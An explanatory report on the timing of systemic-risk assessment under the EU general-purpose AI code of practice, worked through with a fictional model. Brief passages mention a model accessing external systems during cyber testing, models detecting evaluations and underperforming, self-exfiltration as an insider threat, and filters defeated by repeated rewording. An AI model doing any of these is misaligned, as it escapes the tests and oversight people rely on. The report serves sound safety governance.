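# When the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI requires systemic risk to be assessed

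## What the code covers and the moments to which it attaches duties

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and one part of it sets duties for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the EU. The Act leaves much of the detail open, so independent experts drafted a code of practice to fill it in. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code was published on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for every provider of a general-purpose AI model, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few providers with the most advanced models. It sets out when they must assess a model's risks, repeat the assessment and report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them.

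A fictional model illustrates when these rules apply. Its developer trains it with 6×10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations a computer performs), notifies the Commission on 2 November 2026 and puts it on the EU market on 1 March 2027.

### Which models count

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many other products. These criteria are hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a rough test. A model should normally count if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. That threshold is roughly the compute typically needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.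 The test has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with ten times as much compute that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition because its task is too narrow.

Under the Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must be specific to such capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The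 fictional model is at six times the threshold, so the presumption applies to it.

The provider can rebut the presumption but bears the burden of proof. It may argue, with benchmark results or forecasts of them, that its model is not among the most advanced. This argument can have merit because the legal test is relative while the threshold is fixed. The European Commission reads "most advanced" as a level that moves as capabilities grow, so a threshold that stays at 10^25 FLOP will cover models increasingly far behind the frontier until the Commission adjusts it. The provider cannot rely on safeguards it has built or plans to build, since a model with good safeguards still has risks that need continued assessment. Its duties also continue while the Commission considers the case, so it cannot delay them by contesting the presumption.

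### What the Act requires, and the first deadline

Article 55 of the Act adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. They must also track and report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

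Article 55 sets no schedule for the evaluations or the risk assessment. A recital of the Act refers to continuous assessment throughout the model's lifecycle, and the Commission's guidelines suggest combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions, but neither gives a specific timetable. The code supplies most of the missing dates for companies that sign it (signatories).

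The Act itself sets one deadline. Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once its model meets the requirement that triggers the presumption or once it knows that the model will meet it. The second condition usually matters more. Companies allocate computing capacity before they train, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run starts, and to keep monitoring actual use if the estimate falls below the threshold. The notification should state the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. For the fictional model, the figure is "6.0×10^25 FLOP". Its notification of 2 November 2026 is on time if the developer learned no earlier than 19 October that training would pass the threshold. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission may still designate the model and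 may fine the provider.

### Placing on the market, making available, and the lifecycle

Several of the chapter's deadlines depend on the date when a company places a model on the market. The Act defines this as the *first* making available of the model on the EU market, so it happens once. Making available covers any supply of the model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. If the fictional developer opens its model to European customers on 1 March 2027 through an API, an interface that lets other software call the model, it places the model on the market that day. If it then adds the model to a phone app in May, it makes the model available again but does not place it on the market a second time.

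A launch confined to the United States in January would not change the date, but the developer does not always control that date. If an American customer built the model into a product and sold it in Europe in February, the European Commission would treat the model as on the EU market from February. The original developer would be its provider, unless it had clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market also include some purely internal uses, where the model is used for processes that are essential to a service for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU. How far the rules apply to other unreleased models is disputed.

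The chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* led by working-group chairs and vice-chairs Samwald, Bengio and colleagues requires a signatory to complete a full systemic risk assessment before placing a model on the market. The rule that a signatory may proceed only if the risks are acceptable is broader, and also covers developing the model, making it available and using it.

The duty to assess risk starts well before either event. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. Any smaller experimental runs before that are not part of the lifecycle. Everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle, so a fine-tuned or compressed version is still the same model. A company therefore cannot escape its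 duties by presenting each update as a new product, and it does not have to start over with each update.

Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative threshold for a significant change is compute equal to a third of that used to train the original model. For the fictional model, that would be 2×10^25 FLOP, more than most businesses will ever use to adapt a model.

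All of this is the Commission's interpretation. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and signatories have less room to disagree than other providers because they agree, in one of the chapter's recitals, that the chapter should follow AI Office guidance on the Act.

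### Legal standing and dates

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes offer. A provider that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess.

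In the code's objectives, Samwald and colleagues state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory could therefore, in principle, meet every deadline in the chapter and still be in breach of Article 55. European harmonised standards would give stronger protection, because Article 55 gives a provider that complies with such a standard a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers.

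The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith and work with them towards full compliance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties, including through fines. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the available measures. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Neither concession applies to the fictional model, because its developer notifies the Commission three months after enforcement began.

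An amending law arrived just before enforcement did. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) carries the date 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It appears to have left the rules described here alone:

- The European Commission's *Article 52* reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, with labels on the passages that the Omnibus changed. The notification rule has no such label.
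- The definitions of placing on the market and making available in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, match the wording that the Commission quoted in July 2025.
- The amended *Article 111* keeps 2 August 2027 as the deadline for older models.

The Omnibus mostly changed rules outside the chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises it as a delay for high-risk AI systems, new bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, and simpler documentation for smaller firms. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the AI Office now has exclusive oversight of AI systems when the same provider developed both the system and its underlying model. This widens the office's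 oversight of products but leaves the timetable for the chapter on models unchanged.

### Two documents and a calendar

The chapter's procedure uses two documents. The first is the Framework, which each company has one of and which describes how the company manages systemic risk in general. It contains the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the safeguards that each level of capability would require, who is responsible for what inside the company, and the trigger points at which the company will run quick, lighter-touch evaluations. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far.

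The Model Report applies those criteria to a particular model. In it, the company explains in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable, describes the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail, and gives the evaluation results. Normally each model has its own report, but Samwald and colleagues allow a joint one where the assessment of one model cannot be understood without reference to another. The company sends both documents to the AI Office. The public may see only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

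A signatory must first confirm its Framework, which means obtaining the approvals its own governance requires. It must do so no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The earlier deadline governs, so the two-week limit matters only when less than six weeks separate notification from release. The fictional developer has seventeen weeks between the two, so its Framework is due four weeks after notification, on 30 November 2026. The signatory must give the AI Office access to the Framework within five business days of confirming it.

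| Stage | What the signatory must do | When | Fictional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| During development | Notify the Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will meet it | 2 November 2026 |
| | Confirm the Framework | Four weeks after notification or two weeks before market placement, whichever is earlier | 30 November 2026 |
| | Run lighter-touch evaluations | At the Framework's trigger points, which continue after release | Set by the company |
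| Before market placement | Complete the full assessment | Before placing the model on the market | Before 1 March 2027 |
| | Give the AI Office the Model Report | By market placement, with a short delay possible in some cases | 1 March 2027 |
| Afterwards | Monitor the model | Continuously | From 1 March 2027 |
| | Update the Model Report | When the case for accepting the risks weakens materially; for the company's most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions | By 1 September 2027 |
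| | Assess the Framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it | By 1 March 2028 |

The full assessment in the table has four steps: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, mitigate and start again.

### Why the chapter spreads the work out

The chapter opens with recitals, which are lettered paragraphs that give reasons and guide interpretation. They explain why the drafters did not require only one thorough test before release, although such a rule would have been simpler to write and to check.

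Under recital (a), providers should assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development before and after market placement, and should keep checking whether their mitigations work. A test only on release day would miss too much, because a model can later gain capabilities through further training or access to new tools, and users can find ways around a safeguard that held when the company tested it. Under the same recital, signatories will often need to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

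Without recital (c), the code could require endless retesting. Under the recital, the depth of scrutiny, and especially the detail of documentation and reporting, should be proportionate to the risk at each point of the lifecycle, and signatories need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. The code's lighter-touch evaluations and its permission to reuse parts of earlier work in a full assessment follow from these principles. The weakness is that the company first decides whether its earlier assessments are "still appropriate", and it has an obvious interest in finding that they are. The AI Office can challenge that judgement, but often only after the company has acted on it.

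Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data are missing or too poor to permit a complete assessment. When signatories identify risks, they should extrapolate from current adoption rates and from the direction of research and development. A company therefore cannot leave a risk off its list merely because nobody has yet measured the harm, if the trend points towards it. The recital does not order a company to stop whenever the evidence is thin.

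## Assessing risk during development

A signatory's first task is to prepare its Framework. The code's Safety and Security chapter requires the Framework to take into account the models a company is developing as well as those it already offers or uses. A company that wrote its Framework for an earlier model must therefore make sure the Framework also fits the new one. The Framework may describe most processes at a high level, but it must justify some choices, including its trigger points. It must also be "state-of-the-art", which in the chapter's glossary means going beyond best practice.

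### When the Framework is due

The fictional developer must meet the four-week limit, which ends on 30 November 2026, even though the two-week limit ends on 15 February 2027. If it confirmed the Framework on 20 January 2027, it would meet the later limit but still be more than seven weeks late. A summary that gives only the two-week limit, or treats the two as alternatives, would put this developer's deadline eleven weeks too late.

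The two-week limit can set the deadline when a company notifies the Commission late in a model's development. If the developer had learned only in late January that extra training would take a nearly finished model past the threshold, and had notified the Commission on 1 February, the four-week limit would have ended on release day. The two-week limit would therefore have set the deadline at 15 February.

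Since the Act gives a provider at most two weeks to notify, a signatory has at most six weeks to confirm its Framework from the day it knows that a model will pass the threshold. Training may already be under way by then. The chapter does not require a signatory to confirm its Framework before starting the pre-training run, but the duty to assess the model applies from the first day of that run. A signatory that starts the run before confirming its Framework therefore tests the model under a plan it has not yet formally approved.

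A developer must give the AI Office unredacted access to its Framework, and to each update, within five business days of confirming it. If the fictional developer uses all the time it has, the office gets access to the Framework by 7 December 2026. Training can continue without the office's approval of the Framework, so the office may first see a poor set of trigger points after the model has already passed several of them.

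### What happens at a trigger point

Samwald and colleagues give six examples of what a company can base its trigger points on:

- **Time:** for example, a test every month.
- **Training compute:** a test whenever the total reaches a set figure.
- **Development stage:** a test after pre-training, or after each round of later training.
- **User access:** a test before more people can use the model.
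- **Inference compute:** a test before the model may use more computation to answer a question, which often improves its answers.
- **Affordances:** a test before the model gets new means of acting, such as internet access.

The list is not exhaustive, and a company may use one basis or combine several. The points must be "appropriate", but the chapter doesn't set a number of tests or a maximum gap between them.

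The evaluations at these points can be much simpler than those in a full assessment, because they need not follow the chapter's appendix on evaluation quality. In a full assessment, results must be accurate, reproducible and informative about the model's behaviour outside the test. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do (elicitation), at least as well as the people who might misuse it, and must check whether safeguards hold under attack. They need relevant qualifications and enough time, which the chapter suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases. Independent external evaluators must usually run tests too. A lighter-touch evaluation may omit all of this, so it could be as simple as a set of multiple-choice questions that one engineer runs overnight.

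Such a test is useful for screening. A sharp rise in the score is a reason for the company to look more closely, but a low score is weak evidence that the model is safe. The chapter therefore requires signatories to widen or deepen their assessment, or to carry out a full one, based on the results.

Suppose the fictional model solves 15% of a set of hacking exercises at one trigger point and 40% at the next. The developer could widen the assessment by adding other kinds of hacking task, or deepen it by letting the model attempt a complete attack on a simulated network. If these tests also gave cause for concern, the next step would be a full assessment. If the developer then found the risks unacceptable, it could not continue development until it had reduced them. It could reuse any part of the full assessment that was still appropriate in the assessment before release.

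No score makes this escalation compulsory, but the Framework must describe both the trigger points and their "usage". This most naturally means that a company should state in advance what kind of result would lead to more testing. Otherwise, people will decide whether 40% is alarming in the middle of an expensive training run, with a release date in mind.

### An illustration: doubling or fourfold

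This invented example compares the compute and staff time needed to test often with the risk of testing rarely. A developer starts pre-training on 16 November 2026 and uses 10^24 FLOP a day for 60 days. Each test takes 10^23 FLOP and six person-days of work. The developer first tests the model at 10^25 FLOP, then at either every doubling or every fourfold increase in training compute. It can add three tests tied to events: one after post-training (the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and work on tasks), one before the model gets tools and one before staff outside the development team first use it.

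| Scheme | Tests | Total cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling | 3: on 26 November, 6 December and 26 December | 0.5% of training compute, 18 person-days | Gains in the last 20 days of pre-training and in everything that follows |
| Every fourfold increase | 2: on 26 November and 26 December | 0.3% of training compute, 12 person-days | The same gains, and for up to 30 days any that appear between the tests |
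| Every doubling, plus events | 6 | 1% of training compute, 36 person-days | Gains from changes that are not on the list of events, such as more inference compute |
| Every fourfold increase, plus events | 5 | 0.8% of training compute, 30 person-days | The same gains, and for up to 30 days any that appear between the first two tests |

Testing at each doubling adds only one test, on 6 December. If the model acquired a dangerous hacking skill on 1 December, that test could reveal it after five days, whereas under the fourfold scheme it would go unnoticed for 25. Until the skill was discovered, the developer would be protecting the model as if it were weaker than it is. The extra test uses less than 0.2% of the training compute, and training can continue during it because the developer can test a saved copy on other machines.

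Pre-training ends at 6×10^25 FLOP, before the next test under either compute scheme, which would come at 8×10^25 for doubling and 1.6×10^26 for the fourfold scheme. The last third of pre-training therefore goes untested, as does the post-training that turns the result into a useful assistant. For this model, the three event-based tests are more useful than testing at every doubling instead of every fourfold increase. A monthly test would be a sensible backstop for changes that nobody listed in advance.

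### What companies have published

Outsiders can learn little about signatories' trigger points, because signatories need not publish the full Framework and may remove sensitive commercial information from any summary.

OpenAI, which has signed the code, published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025, three months before the code appeared. The framework sets capability levels at which the company must have safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a system that reaches the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. These levels determine what the company must do once it knows how capable a model is, whereas trigger points determine when it has to find out. OpenAI announced evaluations that it could run more often, but one critic objected in *OpenAI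 rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document hardly discusses them. The critic turned instead to OpenAI's system cards, its reports on individual models. Such reports usually appear when a model is released, too late for anyone outside the company to question the test schedule.

That version may be replaced. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new one after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training by trial and error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment across all stages of training. The incident is also a warning about trigger points.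 An evaluation that gives a model tools can create the danger it is meant to measure, so a company should check its containment before such a test.

California's SB 53 requires more openness than the code on this point, since developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic, another signatory, published its Frontier Compliance Framework under that law in December 2025. For companies subject to both the law and the code, the Californian framework may be the best public guide to what they have told the AI Office, though the contents may differ.

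A detailed public list of trigger points comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and has not itself signed the code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer, and METR explicitly does not present it as state of the art. The developer would run a test:

- at each doubling of effective compute, a measure that counts improvements in training methods as if they were extra compute;
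- after each phase of post-training;
- before new teams get access;
- before the model gets new tools or other abilities;
- before the company uses the model for significant internal operations;
- when benchmarks show new capabilities.

This resembles the illustration's third scheme but covers internal use more broadly. It leaves a blank for the developer to justify the chosen points. Writing that justification is the harder part, because the developer would need evidence of how quickly dangerous capabilities can emerge between tests.

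### What changed from the March 2025 draft

METR's doubling interval has a precedent in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which was more specific about the development phase than the final text published four months later.

| Subject | March 2025 draft | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | In place when the company plans the model, and at the latest four weeks after notification | Confirmed within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before market placement |
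| Test points | Company defines and documents them before training starts | Company describes and justifies them in the Framework |
| Suggested interval | For example, every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute | None |
| Looking ahead | At each point, company checks whether the model could reach a risk tier without adequate safeguards before the next point | No such check at each point |
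| Pausing | Company needs procedures to detect changes that warrant a pause | No separate procedure, but development may proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| Security | At least level SL3 on a scale by the research organisation RAND | A goal that the company sets, within limits |

The suggested interval was only an example, so removing it did not change any duty. But its removal left the AI Office without a figure to cite against a company that tested at, say, every tenfold increase.

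The loss of the look-ahead check matters more. Under the draft, the fictional developer would have had to ask at 10^25 FLOP whether its model might reach a new risk tier by 2×10^25. If so, it would have needed the right safeguards in place before the model got there. The final chapter partly replaces this check. Companies must leave a safety margin for later capability gains when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must act if they can foresee that it will soon become unacceptable. But these rules apply to the formal decision on whether risk is acceptable, and a lighter-touch evaluation with an unremarkable result may never lead to one.

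The final text also improves on the draft by including in its list of bases elapsed time and inference compute, which were not among the draft's examples.

### Forecasting the next risk tier

For each systemic risk that has risk tiers, the company must make a separate forecast of when its models will reach the next tier. For example, an August 2025 version of METR's template includes a cyber offence tier that a model reaches when it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A company whose models had not reached that tier would forecast when one of them will.

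Samwald and colleagues accept a forecast expressed as a range of dates or a probability distribution. The fictional developer might put the chance of reaching its next cyber tier at 20% by June 2027 and 60% by the end of that year. It would also have to state its main uncertainties and its assumptions, such as how much compute it plans to use. The forecast matters because some safeguards take months to build, and a company that starts only when a test shows the new capability will finish them too late.

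The March 2025 draft went further than the final text. It called for a forecast for every capability-based tier that none of the company's models on the market had reached, with numbers where possible. Companies were also expected to refine and validate their estimates over time, for instance against historical trends. The final text requires companies to keep the Framework up to date but does not expressly call for them to check how earlier forecasts turned out. Without such a check, a company could repeat the same forecasting error every year.

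The Signatory Taskforce, the Commission's forum for companies that have signed the code, discussed how to make these forecasts at its third meeting on 27 March 2026. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants considered combining estimates from different companies into an overall industry view. The code permits this. Pooling can even out individual errors and lets a company contribute without revealing its plans to competitors. But the average company reaches a tier later than the leading one, so a pooled forecast would be too late for the leader's models. Each company's Framework has to state when that company expects to reach the tier, and an industry figure can only be one input to that estimate.

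A company might keep its forecasts vague for fear that the AI Office will later hold it to them. One of the chapter's recitals reduces that concern by treating information about future developments as subject to change.

### Protecting a model before release

Anyone with enough hardware and a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's restrictions and train it further. Later safeguards are therefore of little use if an attacker steals the weights before release. For this reason, the code requires cybersecurity throughout the model's lifecycle, until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

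Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it must be able to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. The chapter describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. The draft's SL3 requirement was also aimed at well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders, so the minimum may not have fallen far. The main change is that a company no longer has to meet a level on an outside scale. It must only explain in the Model Report how far its measures align with relevant standards or guidance, such as RAND's.

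The required measures include keeping a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, and setting alerts for copying to devices the company does not manage. The company also checks at least every six months which people and software have access, and vets staff who could reach the weights. It isolates models during use so that they cannot copy themselves out, since the chapter counts AI models among possible insider threats. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

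Companies may introduce these protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. This is reasonable for a long training run, because an early version may be no better than models that anyone can download. The code also exempts a model from the entire security commitment while its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with publicly available weights. Under the glossary's definition, this comparison applies to a single version of a model, so a partly trained version could be exempt even if the finished model is not.

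The company then depends on its trigger points to notice when the exemption ends. If the fictional model overtook the best downloadable model on 1 December and the next test were on 26 December, its weights could go without the required protection for 25 days. Theft in that period would be irreversible. METR's template avoids this problem for its cyber tier by requiring SL3 security before the company develops a model that reaches the tier. Companies that add security in stages should also put each stage in place early, based on what the model may be able to do by the next test.

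### How the tests can fail

Training compute is a convenient basis for trigger points because a company can measure it exactly, but capabilities can grow with little more of it. OpenAI has acknowledged that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs. Post-training might add 5% to the fictional model's training compute and still make it far better at long tasks. More inference compute or new tools can also improve the model without adding to that total. If a Framework's trigger points relied only on training compute, these changes would not lead to testing.

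Unfinished models are also hard to test well. A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and may not follow instructions, so it can fail a question even when it has the knowledge to answer it. Better elicitation, such as a short round of fine-tuning before the test, can fix this, but a lighter-touch evaluation need not include it. Some models may also detect that they are being evaluated and underperform, which the chapter's glossary includes in its definition of deception. A company can allow for both problems by investigating at a lower score than it would for a finished model.

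A third difficulty is that quick tests can miss how much a model helps its users. *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”*, Inference Magazine's response to the March 2025 draft, used the example of a student who built a small nuclear fusor in his kitchen in 36 hours with the help of a chatbot. An automated quiz could measure how much the model knew about fusors, but not how much it sped up the student's work, which is what matters for the risk. The magazine reasonably doubted that any company would stop training over a quiz score. Tests that could justify such a decision require a lot of computing capacity, and their results can be hard to interpret. A company might have to give a long task to 100 copies of the model and then decide what it means if six succeed. Because computing capacity is scarce, every such test displaces research.

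The final code calls for frequent quick tests, and for more demanding ones when the quick results justify them. This works only if scores on the quick tests rise before the danger does. That seems plausible for knowledge of chemistry, since a model that fails basic questions is unlikely to guide someone through a synthesis. It is less convincing for loss of control, where the concern is partly what a model tends to do when nobody is testing it.

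The remaining problem is that companies have an incentive to test less often, because frequent tests cost money and may produce results that delay a release. A company can describe a fourfold interval as proportionate, and the AI Office will find that hard to disprove without published evidence on how fast capabilities emerge.

### How much choice companies should have

There is still a good case for letting companies choose their trigger points. They know their own training methods, and a fixed interval that suits one run may be useless for another, as the fictional model's untested final third shows. A rule based on training compute would have become outdated once companies began to gain so much from post-training and inference. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* addresses this risk in its drafting principles, which call for balancing specific commitments with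 the flexibility to respond to technological change, and for avoiding unnecessary proxy measures, which companies can game.

The same principles also called for measures specific enough that providers know how to meet them. Inference Magazine argued that the draft was not specific enough. It counted 107 uses of "appropriate" in the safety section and warned that a future official could interpret the word so strictly that companies would have to pause training repeatedly. The final glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which narrows the word only slightly. This flexibility lets a company choose first, but the company cannot be sure that the AI Office will later accept its choice.

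Guidance could reduce that uncertainty without a change to the code. In a statement collected in *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's chairs asked the AI Office for ongoing guidance on how to comply as new developments arise. They had drafted the chapter assuming that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. With so few companies, the office can examine each one's trigger points and compare them.

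On balance, the drafters were right to leave the interval open, but they should have kept the look-ahead check and the duty to fix test points before training. These would have made it harder for companies to move a test after an awkward result, and made companies less likely to discover a dangerous capability before the protection for it was ready. Neither requirement would have tied them to a particular measure of progress. A signatory can still write both into its Framework, and the AI Office can ask those that do not to explain why.

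## The full assessment before a model is placed on the market

The full assessment has four steps and must end in a decision, unlike trigger-point tests, which a company uses to see where it should look more closely. The fictional developer has to finish the assessment before 1 March 2027. It already has reason to worry about cyber offence, because its model's score on hacking exercises rose from 15% to 40% between two trigger points. Cyber offence is the running example below, and all the figures for it are invented.

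### Identifying the risks

Samwald and colleagues name four systemic risks that every signatory must examine:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where the model helps someone carry out an attack or contributes to an accident.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence, where the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
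- Harmful manipulation, where someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks by listing candidates under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power. The signatory must consider what it knows about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office.

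A candidate risk counts only if it meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, and the company can sometimes dispute whether it does. Suppose there is evidence that long conversations with chatbots harm some users' mental health. If much weaker models cause the same harm, the company could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities and leave it out. The company cannot exclude the four named risks this way, and must take them through the remaining steps even if it expects to find little.

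For each risk, the company then writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. The fictional developer writes two for cyber offence. In one, criminals with moderate skills use the model to find and exploit flaws in hospital software. In the other, the model attacks a system outside its task while working for a legitimate customer, which is also a loss-of-control scenario. The chapter leaves the number and detail of scenarios to the company. Later steps build on these scenarios, so if the company leaves out a route to harm, it may never test for it.

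### Analysing each risk

The analysis starts with information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past attacks, research literature, interviews with experts and the capabilities of other models on the market. This information helps the company design its evaluations, which can include question sets, practical tasks, simulations, attempts by experts to make the model misbehave, and studies of how much better people perform with the model than without it. Some testing must be open-ended, because testing only for expected abilities will miss unexpected ones.

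Risk modelling then traces the steps from a model's abilities to actual harm. In the hospital scenario, attackers have to choose a target, find a flaw, write code that exploits it, move through the network and cause damage. A model that is good at finding flaws may change little if the attackers usually fail at moving through the network, but it is much more dangerous if finding flaws is what has held them back.

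The company must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Samwald and colleagues accept anything from a one-word rating such as "moderate" to a probability distribution. The fictional developer might put the yearly chance of a successful attack of this kind at 1–5% and the damage at €100 million to €1 billion. The expected damage would be between €1 million and €50 million a year. A range this wide is of limited use for deciding on a release, but it shows how uncertain the company is, which a rating of "moderate" would not.

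The fifth part of the analysis is monitoring after release. A new model has no monitoring data yet, so the company has to rely on what it has learned from earlier or similar models.

### How good the evaluations must be

Evaluations in the full assessment must meet the standards in the chapter's Appendix 3, which lighter-touch evaluations may ignore. To elicit the model's capabilities, testers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. If criminals could give the fictional model hacking software and let it try a task many times, testers must do the same.

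Evaluators also need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. Suppose the release version solves 35% of a set of hacking tasks because it refuses many of them, while a version without refusal training solves 60%. The 60% figure is closer to what an attacker could achieve after breaking the safeguards, and the gap shows how heavily the company relies on those safeguards.

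That reliance determines how thoroughly the company must test the safeguards. It has to check whether they work as planned, whether people can get around them or already have, and how likely they are to become less effective. For example, a filter that stops 98% of harmful requests can still fail against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 different wordings would have about a 64% chance of getting through. Real attempts are not independent, so the company can find the actual figure only by testing the filter under attack.

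The teams that evaluate the model must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Suggested ways to qualify include holding a doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, and having three years' relevant work experience. The teams also need enough computing capacity to repeat tests, and engineering support to find software faults that make a model look less capable than it is.

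Even well-equipped teams may be unable to meet the requirement that results be a good guide to behaviour outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results are very informative beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of the code's vice-chairs, told NPR that evaluations were getting less accurate as AI systems became more complex. Testing for longer in the same setting does not remove this weakness, so a company has to allow for it when judging the results.

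### Independent external evaluators

A company must use independent external evaluators for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. It does not need them if its model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model. It may also go ahead without them if it searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone suitable. In that case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

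Under the chapter's glossary, an "independent external" evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An evaluator that gets much of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting that standard, and so might one that fears losing access after a critical report. NPR described an imbalance of power between evaluators and AI companies, and potential conflicts of interest. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, the AI Office sought experts for a workshop on the independence and qualifications that evaluators should have. By late November, the Commission had announced the office's report on the workshop. A strict standard would make results more credible but leave fewer evaluators to choose from, and more companies might then be able to use the second exception.

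### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in its Framework and must justify them, as the chapter does not set a level. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* summarises the duty as setting acceptable levels of risk in advance and staying below them. The criteria must include risk tiers for the four named risks, but a company may use different criteria for other risks if tiers would be unsuitable.

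Samwald and colleagues require the tiers to be measurable and to be defined in terms of model capabilities, though a company may add other measures, such as what a model tends to do. At least one tier must lie above what the model has reached, since the company could not otherwise recognise the next important increase in risk.

The fictional developer's Framework has three tiers for cyber offence. The second uses the eight-hour threshold from the template by METR (2025).

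| Tier | The model solves half of the hacking challenges that take an expert | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | Refusal training and monitoring of accounts |
| 2 | 8 hours | Also filters that withstand attack, and vetting of users who need hacking abilities |
| 3 | 40 hours | Also no general release |

Reaching a tier does not by itself make a risk unacceptable. A model in tier 2 can still go on the market, but only if the safeguards for that tier are in place and reduce the risk enough.

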